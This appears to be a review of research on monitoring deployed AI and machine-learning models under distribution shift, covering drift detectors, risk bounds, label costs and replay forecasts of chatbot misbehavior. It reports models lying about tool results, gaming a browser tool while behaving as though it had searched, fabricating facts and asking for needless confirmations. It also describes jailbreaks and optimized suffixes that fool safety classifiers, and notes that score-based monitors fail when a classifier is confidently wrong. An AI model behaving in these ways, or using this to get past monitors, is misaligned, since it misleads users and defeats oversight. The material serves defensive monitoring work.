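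They needed labels to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They ranked the new images by how confidently a classifier could identify them as new, obtained the correct labels for the top of the list, and checked how often the original model got those images right. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images in the sample. The resulting accuracy is for the most unusual inputs, so it indicates how well the system handles new kinds of input and may differ from the average over all current traffic.

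A recent experiment with models that process radio signals shows that drift can be a poor predictor of worse performance. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) set each detector to raise false alarms 5% of the time under familiar radio conditions, then changed the conditions. The input-drift detector flagged 43% of the time windows in one setting where the model still worked well, but only 13% in another where its errors had grown severely. Overall, it flagged 38% of the degraded windows and 31% of the harmless ones. A detector that monitored the model's internal activations did somewhat better, flagging 58% and 34%. Averaging over five windows, which should reduce noise, raised the alarm rates on harmless windows to 53% for input drift and 60% for activation drift. The detectors had correctly found a change, and averaging made it easier to detect, even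 though it did not degrade the model's performance.

### Prompts from other times, users and places

The largest experiment on language models is reported in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. Seegmiller and Preum took 479,000 English-language prompts from WildChat that people had sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They divided the prompts in three ways: by time, into twelve periods of equal size; by user group, according to when users first appeared and how many prompts a day they sent; and by geography, into nine cities, states and regions. Pairing the groups gave 192 settings, each with one set of prompts for training a model and another for testing it.

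Seegmiller and Preum's method, LENS, compares two fine-tuned copies of the same base model in each setting. The first copy learns from the original prompts and responses in WildChat. The second, called the oracle, learns from prompts that resemble the test prompts. Both copies then answer 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judges which answer is better. They trained three base models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 sets of original prompts, which produced 81 models. They made 57,600 comparisons.

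They measured drift between samples of 1,000 original prompts and 1,000 test prompts in four ways. MAUVE compares clusters of embeddings. The Δ-score is the probability that a random test prompt is at least as typical of the original prompts as a random original prompt is. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two samples share, and perplexity measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the test prompts. For comparison, they measured drift between 72 pairs of random samples from the whole collection.

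| | Time | User group | Geography | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | 64 | 56 | 72 | 72 |
| MAUVE (lower means more drift) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score (lower means more drift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| BLEU (lower means more drift) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity (higher means more drift) | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0186 | 0.0086 |
| Comparisons lost to the oracle | 44% | 87% | 88% | not reported |
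| Comparisons won | 37% | 2% | 1% | not reported |
| Ties | 16% | 9% | 9% | not reported |

On average, GPT-4o preferred the oracle's answer to that of the model trained on the original prompts in 73% of comparisons, though the losing answer may have been only slightly worse. Two equally good models would each lose half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. On the time axis, the models trained on earlier prompts lost 54% of those comparisons, so they were only slightly worse than their oracles. On the user-group axis, the figure was 98%.

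Seegmiller and Preum report that drift and losses moved together on each axis, but they give no correlation coefficient. Both tended to grow as the time between training and testing increased. For user groups and geography, they describe drift and losses as "frequently correlated" and give the example of Tokyo and California, whose prompts were unusually similar (MAUVE of 0.54). The model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's, compared with an average of 88% for geography.

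Across axes, the amount of drift did not predict how often models lost. User groups drifted least by all four measures, yet their models lost about twice as often as the time-shifted ones. The Tokyo model faced about the same drift as the average time-shifted model, which lost only 44% of its comparisons. An operator could not have predicted which of these loss rates to expect from the MAUVE score alone.

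Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how the oracles were trained. On the time axis, the oracle was trained on every period up to and including the test period. When the test prompts came from month 5 and the first model was trained on months 0 to 2, about half of the oracle's training prompts also came from months 0 to 2, so the two models had similar training data. For user groups and geography, the oracle was trained only on prompts from the group being tested, which made it a specialist. The loss rate therefore depends on how specialized the oracle is as well as on how far the prompts have drifted.

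The prompts themselves suggest another reason. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts chosen to illustrate the shifts and found that heavy users often sent the same template again and again, such as a request for a very short reply with no introduction. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts from such users may learn habits that suit nobody else. A general-purpose assistant, trained on much broader data, might lose far less when new users arrive. (The geographic drift is also partly a change of language, since one of the Paris prompts that passed the English-language filter was in French.)

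The design's biggest gap for a safety estimate is that it does not compare a model's performance on the new prompts with its performance on the old ones. A model could answer both sets equally well and still lose to a specialist. The judge rated helpfulness, accuracy and detail, and the researchers used a version of WildChat without toxic conversations, so the losses contain almost no information about harmful outputs. Doubling the size of the model did not help. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 89% of its comparisons on the user-group axis, and the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 88%. Both are small by current standards, and the experiment does not show how the largest models would perform.

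### Drift multiplied by sensitivity

A measure of the inputs alone leaves out how strongly the system reacts to them. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, combines the two for models with numerical inputs. The drift, s, is the distance between the average input in one period and the average in the period before. The sensitivity, G, is the average squared slope of the model's output in the direction in which the inputs moved. The combined score is

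h = s² × G.

If the inputs move by 0.2 and the slope in that direction is 3, the output changes by about 0.6 and h is 0.36. If the slope is 0.1, the same drift changes the output by only 0.02 and h is 0.0004.

Landers proves that the variance of risk over a deployment is at most a constant times the accumulated value of a similar product. The proof assumes that when the inputs shift, risk changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the model's output.

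An experiment with gas sensors shows why a classifier's sensitivity to drift matters. Classifiers had to identify which of five gases was present from the readings of 16 sensors that aged over three years. Landers trained an ordinary classifier and another with a penalty on sensitivity in the four directions along which the sensors had already been drifting. On 8,523 later measurements, accuracy averaged over the gases was 58% for the ordinary classifier and 68% for the penalized one. Penalizing sensitivity in four random directions instead gave 57%. The classifiers all received the same inputs, so any measure of input drift would have been the same for all of them.

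Landers then tested the score as a monitor, using a model that predicted carbon monoxide levels in an Italian city from sensor and weather readings. After training, the model stayed fixed for 20 two-week periods. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the squared change in risk from one period to the next. A correlation of 1 means the two have the same rank order, and 0 means they have no relationship. The second dataset covers electricity use in the city of Tetouan.

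| Score | Air quality | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Drift alone (s²) | 0.17 | −0.34 |
| Sensitivity alone (G) | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| Product (h), one period | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Product, average of two periods | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Product, average of three periods | 0.35 | 0.34 |

On the air-quality data, the averaged product predicted changes in risk better than drift alone, and chance would not easily explain the difference for the two-period average. Without averaging, the product did worse than drift alone. Landers doesn't report results for averaged drift alone, so smoothing may account for some of the improvement. On the electricity data, sensitivity alone did about as well as the averaged product, but those data cover only six monthly periods, too few for a firm conclusion.

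A high score can also mean that the system is getting better, because Landers squared the change in risk and so counted a large improvement the same as a large deterioration. An operator could use such a score to decide when to look more closely, but would still need labels to learn whether the system had improved or deteriorated.

Risk can also change when a model's output is insensitive to drift. In a simulation, Landers trained models whose output hardly responded to the drift, then varied how quickly the correct answer changed along the path of the inputs. Risk stayed almost constant when the correct answer did not depend on the input. When it did, risk changed even though the models' outputs barely did, and the bound based on sensitivity alone failed in all 400 runs. This was a pure input shift, because the conditional risk of each input was fixed. Risk fell because the models kept favoring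 the same answer, which became correct more often along the path. If that answer had become correct less often, risk would have risen with equally little change in the outputs.

### Repairing an estimate when the shift is known

If an operator knows which categories of input have become more common, reweighting the old test results can sometimes restore a guarantee without new labels. Priye and colleagues tested this on CLINC, a dataset of queries to a virtual assistant. Their system answers only when a confidence score exceeds a threshold, chosen so that at least 90% of its answers should be correct. When they raised the share of queries outside the assistant's supported tasks to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers given under the old threshold were correct.

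Reweighting with the exact new shares raised the share of answers that were correct to 93.5%, which met the target, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. When Priye and colleagues had a classifier estimate the new shares from the inputs, the system answered 68.7% of queries, but only 86.7% of the answers were correct, which was below the target.

Some of that effect comes from lost data. Priye and colleagues performed the exact reweighting by discarding old examples at random until the remaining mixture matched the new one. If 6.25% of the old examples were unsupported queries, as in their evaluation pool, then reaching 30% means keeping all of those and discarding most of the rest, which leaves only about a fifth of the examples. The smaller sample raises the upper confidence bound on the error rate, so the system has to be more selective to stay within the limit.

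Reweighting cannot correct for a change in conditional risk. Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by marking a fraction of the correct, highly confident answers as errors. The queries stayed the same, so there was nothing to reweight. When the fraction was 5%, recalibrating on freshly labeled queries brought the share of correct answers to 91.3%, but the system answered only 51.7% of queries. At 10%, recalibration never produced a threshold that met the target, and the system stopped answering. Raising the threshold could not help much because the new errors were among the most confident answers.

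Small changes of this kind are also hard to detect with labels. One monitor labeled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points in time. Within 2,000 labeled probes, it detected only 11.3% of the changes with a fraction of 2.5%. Users have already received the bad answers by the time such a monitor raises an alarm.

### Shifts in the inputs to safety classifiers

Many AI services use a safety classifier, a separate model that scores each prompt for danger and can block it. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested whether these scores can be used to detect a shift in the inputs. The experiment used two language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion), and two much smaller classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Leong's monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference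 sample and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold.

Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 shifted ones. There were five kinds of shifted prompts:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts rewritten in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
- jailbreaks from public collections
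- prompts with a suffix that an algorithm had optimized to fool a classifier.

In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. It raised an alarm on the shifted stream in the other 106 runs too, but these failed because the alarm came before the shift began or because the monitor also raised one on the matching stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. False alarm rates ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa.

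The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Detecting paraphrases took 28 prompts with DeBERTa and 70 with Llama Guard, while detecting optimized suffixes took 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard. An operator therefore cannot assume that a delay measured on one classifier will apply to another.

These detection rates are weak evidence of whether the classifiers had become less accurate. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so a perfect classifier would score the two sets very differently and set off the alarm, while a classifier fooled by the new prompts would score both sets low. Leong found this pattern with 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa. Where the suffix was intact, DeBERTa scored them at about 0.01, like ordinary safe prompts, and its monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard classified most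 of the same prompts as dangerous and its scores rose sharply, but its monitor raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs, which suggests that 22 prompts were too few for a reliable test. Despite the small sample, it is clear that a monitor based on a classifier's own scores is weakest when the classifier is confidently wrong.

Flaws in the prompts also make the results harder to interpret. The software cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, so two thirds of the long texts reached the classifiers without the harmful passage. The language model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes refused, and those refusals went into the test as if they were paraphrases. Removing most of the refusals in a smaller rerun made little difference.

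False alarm rates were higher than the headline figures when harmless traffic was more varied. When Leong mixed safe prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

The monitor was also slow to detect small, persistent changes. In a simulation, it reached an 80% detection rate only when at least 20% of prompts were of the new kind. A CUSUM test required only 4%, but took about 930 prompts. CUSUM's false alarm rate on mixed safe traffic is unclear, because it was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy.

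Leong also tried to repair the classifiers' prediction sets after an alarm by giving more weight to old labeled examples that resembled the new prompts. The weights came from a simple model trained to separate old prompts from new ones using their embeddings, which had 768 to 4,096 dimensions. With only a few hundred examples, the model separated them perfectly for three of the four classifiers. All the old examples were therefore classed as unlike the new prompts and given the same minimum weight, which amounts to almost no correction. The output included no warning of this.

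Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% on the jailbreak prompts, and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%, close to the 90% target. Leong did not test this on the other shifts. The old labeled examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the experiment changed more than the inputs, and the method's usual justification does not apply. Priye and colleagues had an easier task because they reweighted two known categories, both present in the old data.

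### What a constructed shift can establish

When researchers create a shift, they know when it began and what it changed, which operators of real services rarely do. This makes such experiments useful for disproving general rules, even when the examples are unrealistic. The experiment with COIL-100 photographs showed that a large, easily detected shift can be harmless, and the one with relabeled CLINC answers showed that performance can fall without any drift in the inputs.

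An experiment can show how often an alarm signals a real problem only if its mix of harmful and harmless conditions is realistic. The radio experiment's input-drift detector flagged 38% of degraded windows and 31% of harmless ones. If one window in ten were degraded, 1,000 windows would produce 38 correct alarms and 279 false ones, so only 12% of alarms would point to a real problem. If half of the windows were degraded, 55% would. The experimenter chose the mix, so the experiment can't be used to determine which figure applies in practice.

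The choice of shifts also affects the measured correlation between drift and performance. If researchers apply one harmful alteration to more and more images, the drift score and the error rate will both rise, and the correlation will look strong. The correlation will be weaker if they include many kinds of alteration, some of which the system handles well. A high correlation in one of these experiments may therefore be due more to the choice of shifts than to the quality of the drift measure.

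To learn whether input drift predicts harm from a deployed assistant, researchers would have to keep one system fixed, let its traffic change naturally, and repeatedly measure both the drift and the rate of harmful outputs. LENS comes closest to the natural traffic this requires, because its prompts came from real users, but it measured preference for a rival model's answers rather than harmful outputs. Landers followed fixed models through real changes and measured their errors directly, but those models predicted gas types, pollution and electricity use.

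## Experiments on tracking risk directly after deployment

An operator who can label outcomes from current traffic can estimate the current risk directly, rather than infer it from changes in the inputs, and raise an alarm only when risk has risen by more than a stated tolerance. A shift is harmful if it raises risk by more than that tolerance and benign otherwise, however large the shift. Direct tracking also catches conditional shifts, which input monitors miss, but getting enough labels is difficult.

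### Comparing two confidence bounds

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that works in three steps:

1. Before release, the operator uses labeled test examples to compute an upper confidence bound on the old risk.
2. After release, the operator labels outcomes as they arrive and keeps updating a lower confidence bound on the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began.
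3. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The lower bound is anytime-valid, like the betting tests described earlier. A false alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The outcomes must be independent and the loss must have a known maximum, but the distribution can keep changing and the shift can take any form.

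One of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations shows why the size of a shift is a poor guide to harm. A classifier had to separate two overlapping classes, the first of which made up 25% of the original examples. The set-up implies that the classifier gets about 33% of the first class and 6% of the second wrong, for an overall error rate of 12.7%. The error rate falls to 8.7% if the first class shrinks to 10% of the examples, and rises to 30% if it grows to 90%. Under their chosen tolerance of five percentage points, the shift becomes harmful once the first class exceeds about 44% of the examples.

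Uncertainty about the old risk can keep the monitor from detecting a harmful shift. With 1,000 labeled test examples, the upper bound on the old risk was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. The lower bound on the new risk therefore has to pass about 20.2% to cause an alarm, although any error rate above 17.7% is harmful. A shift that raises the error rate to 19% will probably never cause an alarm, however many new outcomes the operator labels. Detecting it would require a larger original test.

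The running average also slows detection after a long period of low risk. Suppose the risk stays at 1% for 10,000 labeled outcomes and then jumps to 4%, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The running risk takes another 5,000 outcomes to reach 2%, and the lower bound takes longer. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. As with CUSUM, this guarantees a minimum average time to a false alarm but no longer limits the total chance of one.

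### Benign and harmful changes to images

Podkopaev and Ramdas also trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and fed it altered ones in batches of 50, testing for a 10% increase in the error rate. They blurred the digits, drew a zigzag over them, or moved them. Over 50 repetitions, only moving the digits was consistently harmful, although to a human eye it is arguably the mildest of the three changes.

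A second experiment added fog to small photographs. The model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the set was supposed to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. A drop of up to five percentage points in that rate was considered tolerable. Of three levels of fog, only the heaviest consistently caused a larger drop. Fog did less damage when the model gave larger sets, so a change in the inputs that harms one system can be harmless to a more cautious one.

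In these experiments every outcome had a label, which is rarely true after release. Researchers have tried several ways to manage with fewer.

### Predicting errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels after release with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The second model's predictions can be poor, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones. The method flags inputs whose predicted error exceeds a cutoff, which is chosen using labeled data from before release so that most flagged inputs have large errors. After release, it measures the share of inputs that are flagged, subtracts the rate of mistaken flags measured before release, and compares bounds in the same way as Podkopaev and Ramdas.

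The false alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that mistaken flags do not become more common after release. Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption against the true labels and found it held for only about half of the shifts they tested. In the other half, the increase was often below 0.01. An increase of 0.01 matters little when the tolerance is several percentage points, but it is ten times the upper confidence bound of 0.001 from the 3,000-input audit in the first section.

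The experiments used US census data. Each model was trained to predict whether a person in one state earned more than $50,000 in 2014, then applied to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, while simply averaging the predicted errors detected 1%. Only 1.9% of the method's alarms were false, but this figure depends on how many of the tested shifts were harmful, so it does not give the chance that a harmless stream will cause an alarm. The shift began at step 3,300, and the alarm came an average of 427 unlabeled inputs later.

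These results come from a more sensitive variant of the test, whose guarantee covers only increases in the large errors that the second model flags. The variant that covers all large errors had fewer false alarms but detected much less, and it detected nothing in an experiment with California house prices.

Amoukou and colleagues also compared their error predictor with Detectron, which trains new classifiers to agree with the original model on old data and disagree with it on new data. On samples of 100 inputs taken before any shift had begun, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 cases, and the error predictor raised none. On the largest samples, which included shifts, Detectron detected 98% of the harmful ones and the error predictor detected 74%. However, 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of the error predictor's.

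An error predictor sees only inputs, so like any input monitor it misses changes in conditional risk.

### Combining a few labels with many predictions

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a small stream of true labels to correct a much larger number of model-generated ones. Suppose a labeling model judges 4% of the unlabeled outputs harmful. On the outputs that people have also labeled, people judge 3% harmful and the model judges 2% harmful. The model's rate is one percentage point too low on those outputs, so the estimated risk is 4% + 1% = 5%.

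This estimate is correct on average, and the false alarm guarantee holds, no matter how inaccurate the labeling model is. But the outputs that people label must be a random sample of the same traffic. If people label only the conversations that users complain about, the correction will be wrong.

The experiments used one labeled and 15 unlabeled inputs per step. In the first, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, and the running risk passed the limit at about step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the labels, raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. In the second experiment, a small language model began to receive questions that were too hard for it, and its running risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and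 the labels-only method at about step 530.

The predictions therefore saved 30 to 40 labels but required running another model on thousands of inputs. Better labeling models saved more labels. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, the average alarm came at step 450, compared with step 509 for a model with 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a false alarm probability of 25%, which is lenient. In a test of the language model without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below a target of 15%.

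The saving can disappear when harms are rare. If the limit is 1%, the risk is already 2% when monitoring starts, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the paper's approximate formula gives a delay of about 1,560 steps with labels alone. A labeling model that never made a mistake would reduce this to about 1,040 steps, but one whose judgments had a correlation of 0.5 with the truth would increase it to about 1,620. The delay increases because the corrected estimate from a single step can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the confidence bound has to be wider, and a mediocre labeling model does not reduce the variance enough to compensate.

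### Estimating accuracy from detector flags

A third approach starts from an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) uses these flags in an event tree, a diagram engineers use to multiply the probabilities of successive events. The first branch separates familiar inputs from shifted ones, and the second separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

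Detectors make mistakes, so the method first corrects the share of flagged inputs:

shifted share = (flagged share − false flag rate) / (detection rate − false flag rate).

For example, if a detector flags 90% of shifted inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and it flags 22% of current inputs, the share of shifted inputs is (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 20%. On NICO++, a collection of photographs taken in different settings, the classifier's accuracy was 94% on familiar images and about 25% on shifted ones. The estimated accuracy is then 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 80%.

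The formula assumes that the detector's error rates stay constant and that the classifier does about equally well on all shifted inputs. The second assumption was reasonable for NICO++, where accuracy in five new settings ranged from 24% to 27%. It failed for colonoscopy images, where a model that identified growths in 87% of familiar images succeeded on 71%, 74% and 33% of images from three other sources. An operator who used the first source to represent all shifted images would have estimated a 71% success rate for traffic from the third, where the actual rate was 33%.

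Across five datasets, the estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. When shifted inputs were rare, they were usually no better than assuming that accuracy had not changed. A weak detector makes the estimates worse, because the formula then divides by a small number. On one dataset the best detector was right only 61% of the time, averaged over familiar and shifted inputs, so the correction would multiply any sampling error in the flagged share by about 4.5.

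The method produces an estimate rather than an alarm, so it has no guaranteed false alarm rate. Its delay depends on how many recent flags the operator averages. Averaging fewer flags gives a faster but noisier response, while averaging more mixes old traffic with new. Like the error predictor, the method does not detect a change in the conditional risk of familiar inputs.

### Using labels to decide when to intervene

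*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) describes a controller for responding when a system's inputs appear to have changed. The controller uses input signals to estimate the type of drift and set how many labels to request from recent traffic. It then uses a random sample of these labels to compute an anytime-valid upper bound on the current risk. If the bound is below the limit, the system keeps running, with lightweight adjustments where they seem useful. If not, the controller stops giving automatic answers, hands cases to people, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier model.

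This controller lets the system run only as long as the labels show that risk is acceptable, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's test lets it run until the labels show that risk has risen. A shortage of labels therefore stops the system under this controller but delays the alarm under their test.

Lamaakal and colleagues counted every time step with an error rate above 20% as a safety violation. They used tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17), pictures in different styles (DomainNet) and artificially altered photographs (based on CIFAR).

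| Response to drift | Camelyon17 | DomainNet | Altered CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Constant adaptation to new inputs | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Controller without the risk bound | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Controller with the risk bound | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On Camelyon17, the risk bound raised the total operating cost from 18.7 to 24.6 units, still less than half the 58 units for constant adaptation. Detection took 20 steps with the bound and 19 without it.

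Some of the paper's figures need caution. It reports that risk on Camelyon17 took 62 steps to return below the limit, even with the bound. By the paper's own definitions, risk was above the limit for those 62 steps, so there could not have been zero violations. The number of labels is also puzzling. By the paper's formula, certifying an error rate below 20% at step 1,000 takes about 370 labels, even if none of them shows an error. At the listed 0.05 units each, these labels would account for three quarters of the run's total cost. The experiment may have used a tighter bound or left these labels out of the cost.

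Labels also arrived 50 steps late, so each bound was based on traffic from at least 50 steps earlier. A sudden shift could cause harm before the bound reflected it.

### Auditing a fresh sample every time

Power-grid operators face a similar problem when they check that the network would survive the loss of any single line. Fully simulating every possible outage is slow, so they use a quick approximation to decide which outages they can skip. The approximation may become unreliable when a new control system runs the grid differently.

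In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) fully simulates a random sample of outages for each new state of the grid instead of modeling the shift. The method uses the results to find a cutoff on the approximate danger score. With 90% confidence, at most 15% of the outages below this cutoff would overload a line. The method then simulates every outage above the cutoff and skips the rest. If the approximation is bad, the method has to simulate more outages, but the guarantee still holds.

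On a 1,354-node test network after a shift, 33.5% of the outages that the ordinary approximation skipped would have caused an overload. Adding a 10% safety margin made no difference. A cutoff calibrated on old data did worst, at 67.1%. With fresh audits, that share was 1.1%, and the method had to simulate 47% of the outages. Manoharan also tested the guarantee, which allows the share of overloads to exceed 15% in at most 10% of samples. It did so in 5.8% of more than a thousand samples from a 118-node network.

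The method saves fewer simulations when the shift is severe or the limit is strict. After a switch to a control policy that ignored the effects of outages, it had to simulate 84% of outages on a 300-node network. With a limit of 1% instead of 15%, it had to simulate every outage on the two smaller networks, because they had too few outages for a large enough audit. By the zero-failure formula from the first section, an audit that finds no overloads needs 15 samples to certify a limit of 15% at 90% confidence, 230 for 1%, and about 230,000 for 1 in 100,000.

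Fresh labels are quick to produce here because a computer can simulate an outage in about 12 milliseconds. Judging whether a chatbot's medical answer would harm someone takes far longer, and the operator would have to repeat this audit for every new period.

### How many labels it takes to see risk double

Suppose an operator knows the old risk r exactly and labels one random sample of current outcomes. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk. A sample of about 9.1/r outcomes is enough. It contains 9.1 harmful outcomes on average if the risk is unchanged and 18.2 if it has doubled. If the operator raises an alarm at 15 or more harmful outcomes, the chance of a false alarm is 4.5% and the chance of detecting a doubling is 80%.

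| Old risk | Labels needed | Time at 500 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 910 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,100 | 18 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91,000 | 6 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 910,000 | 5 years |

With 500 labels a day, direct tracking is practical for risks of about 1 in 1,000 or more. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, the system and its traffic would change many times before enough labels had been collected.

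These are favorable assumptions. If the operator estimates the old risk from a sample of the same size as the new one, each sample needs about twice as many labels, or 1,800 old and 1,800 new ones at a risk of 1 in 100. Checking continually requires even more labels, as does detecting smaller changes. Detecting a 10% increase takes about 70 times as many labels as detecting a doubling.

Random labeling takes a lot of effort because nearly all the labeled outcomes are harmless. A service with a million requests a day and a risk of 1 in 100,000 produces about ten harmful outcomes a day, and about twenty if the risk doubles. If the operator learned of every one, as happens with plane crashes, a day of traffic would be enough to detect the doubling.

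### When another AI model supplies the labels

An AI judge can label far more outcomes than people can, but its mistakes may outnumber the harms. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outcomes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the risk doubles from 1% to 2%, the flagged share rises from 1.9% to 2.8%, and the operator needs about 1,700 AI labels to detect the change. If the risk doubles from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, the flagged share rises only from 1.0009% to 1.0018%, and the operator needs about 770 million labels.

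More labels do not help if the judge's error rates drift. The correction formula that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues use for detectors also works for a judge, but only while those rates stay constant. If new kinds of request raise the false flag rate from 1% to 1.1%, the flagged share rises by 0.1 percentage points, which is a hundred times the old risk of 1 in 100,000. The operator would see an alarming increase in risk that had not occurred. If the judge became more lenient, it could hide a real increase.

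People can check the judge's flags. In the example with a risk of 1 in 100,000, the judge would screen about a million outcomes and people would review the roughly 10,000 that it flagged, instead of labeling 910,000. This removes the false flags but does not find the harms that the judge misses. If the judge used to catch 90% of harmful outcomes and now catches 45%, the risk can double without changing the number of confirmed harms. To detect such a change, people would have to label a random sample of the unflagged outcomes, where harms are even rarer than in all traffic.

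## What has been measured in deployed systems

On a live service, the users, the model and the software around it can all change in the same week, and any of these changes could increase harmful outputs. OpenAI has tried to separate these causes for ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish figures on how people use their assistants, from which anyone can calculate a lower bound on the drift.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

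In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. They took real conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from harassment to lying about the results of a tool. After the release, they tested the forecast by running the same grader on the new model's replies to real users.

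The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The old conversations are a sample from P and the new ones from Q. A forecast can be wrong because the inputs shift between the old conversations and the new ones, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of the live service.

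The table shows eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the factor by which each prediction was too high or too low.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
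| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two models, and for eight of those, the replay forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. The forecast was closer for only three of the nine categories whose rates changed less. On the preregistered score, replay was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

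Over three releases, the forecasts and the observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a crude forecast that ranked them correctly would have a high correlation.

Replay predicted better than OpenAI's usual safety test, which consists of prompts that had already made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 and the usual test for 7. The evidence that replay predicts exact rates better is weaker. Williams and colleagues filed their first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, and these beat the usual test by a margin that could have been chance (p = 0.13). They then improved the replay software and filed new forecasts after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. For the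 new forecasts, p was 0.047 after the team corrected two data errors that it found later.

### How much of the error came from changed inputs

The 21-fold error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as on those from GPT-5.2. The error then splits into two factors:

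forecast / observed rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / observed rate).

The first factor compares two replays that use the same model and software, so it measures the effect of input shift. The second compares a replay with the live service on the same kind of traffic, so it measures the mismatch between the two environments. The factors can cancel each other out. If the old conversations doubled the rate and the replay software halved it, the forecast would be exactly right.

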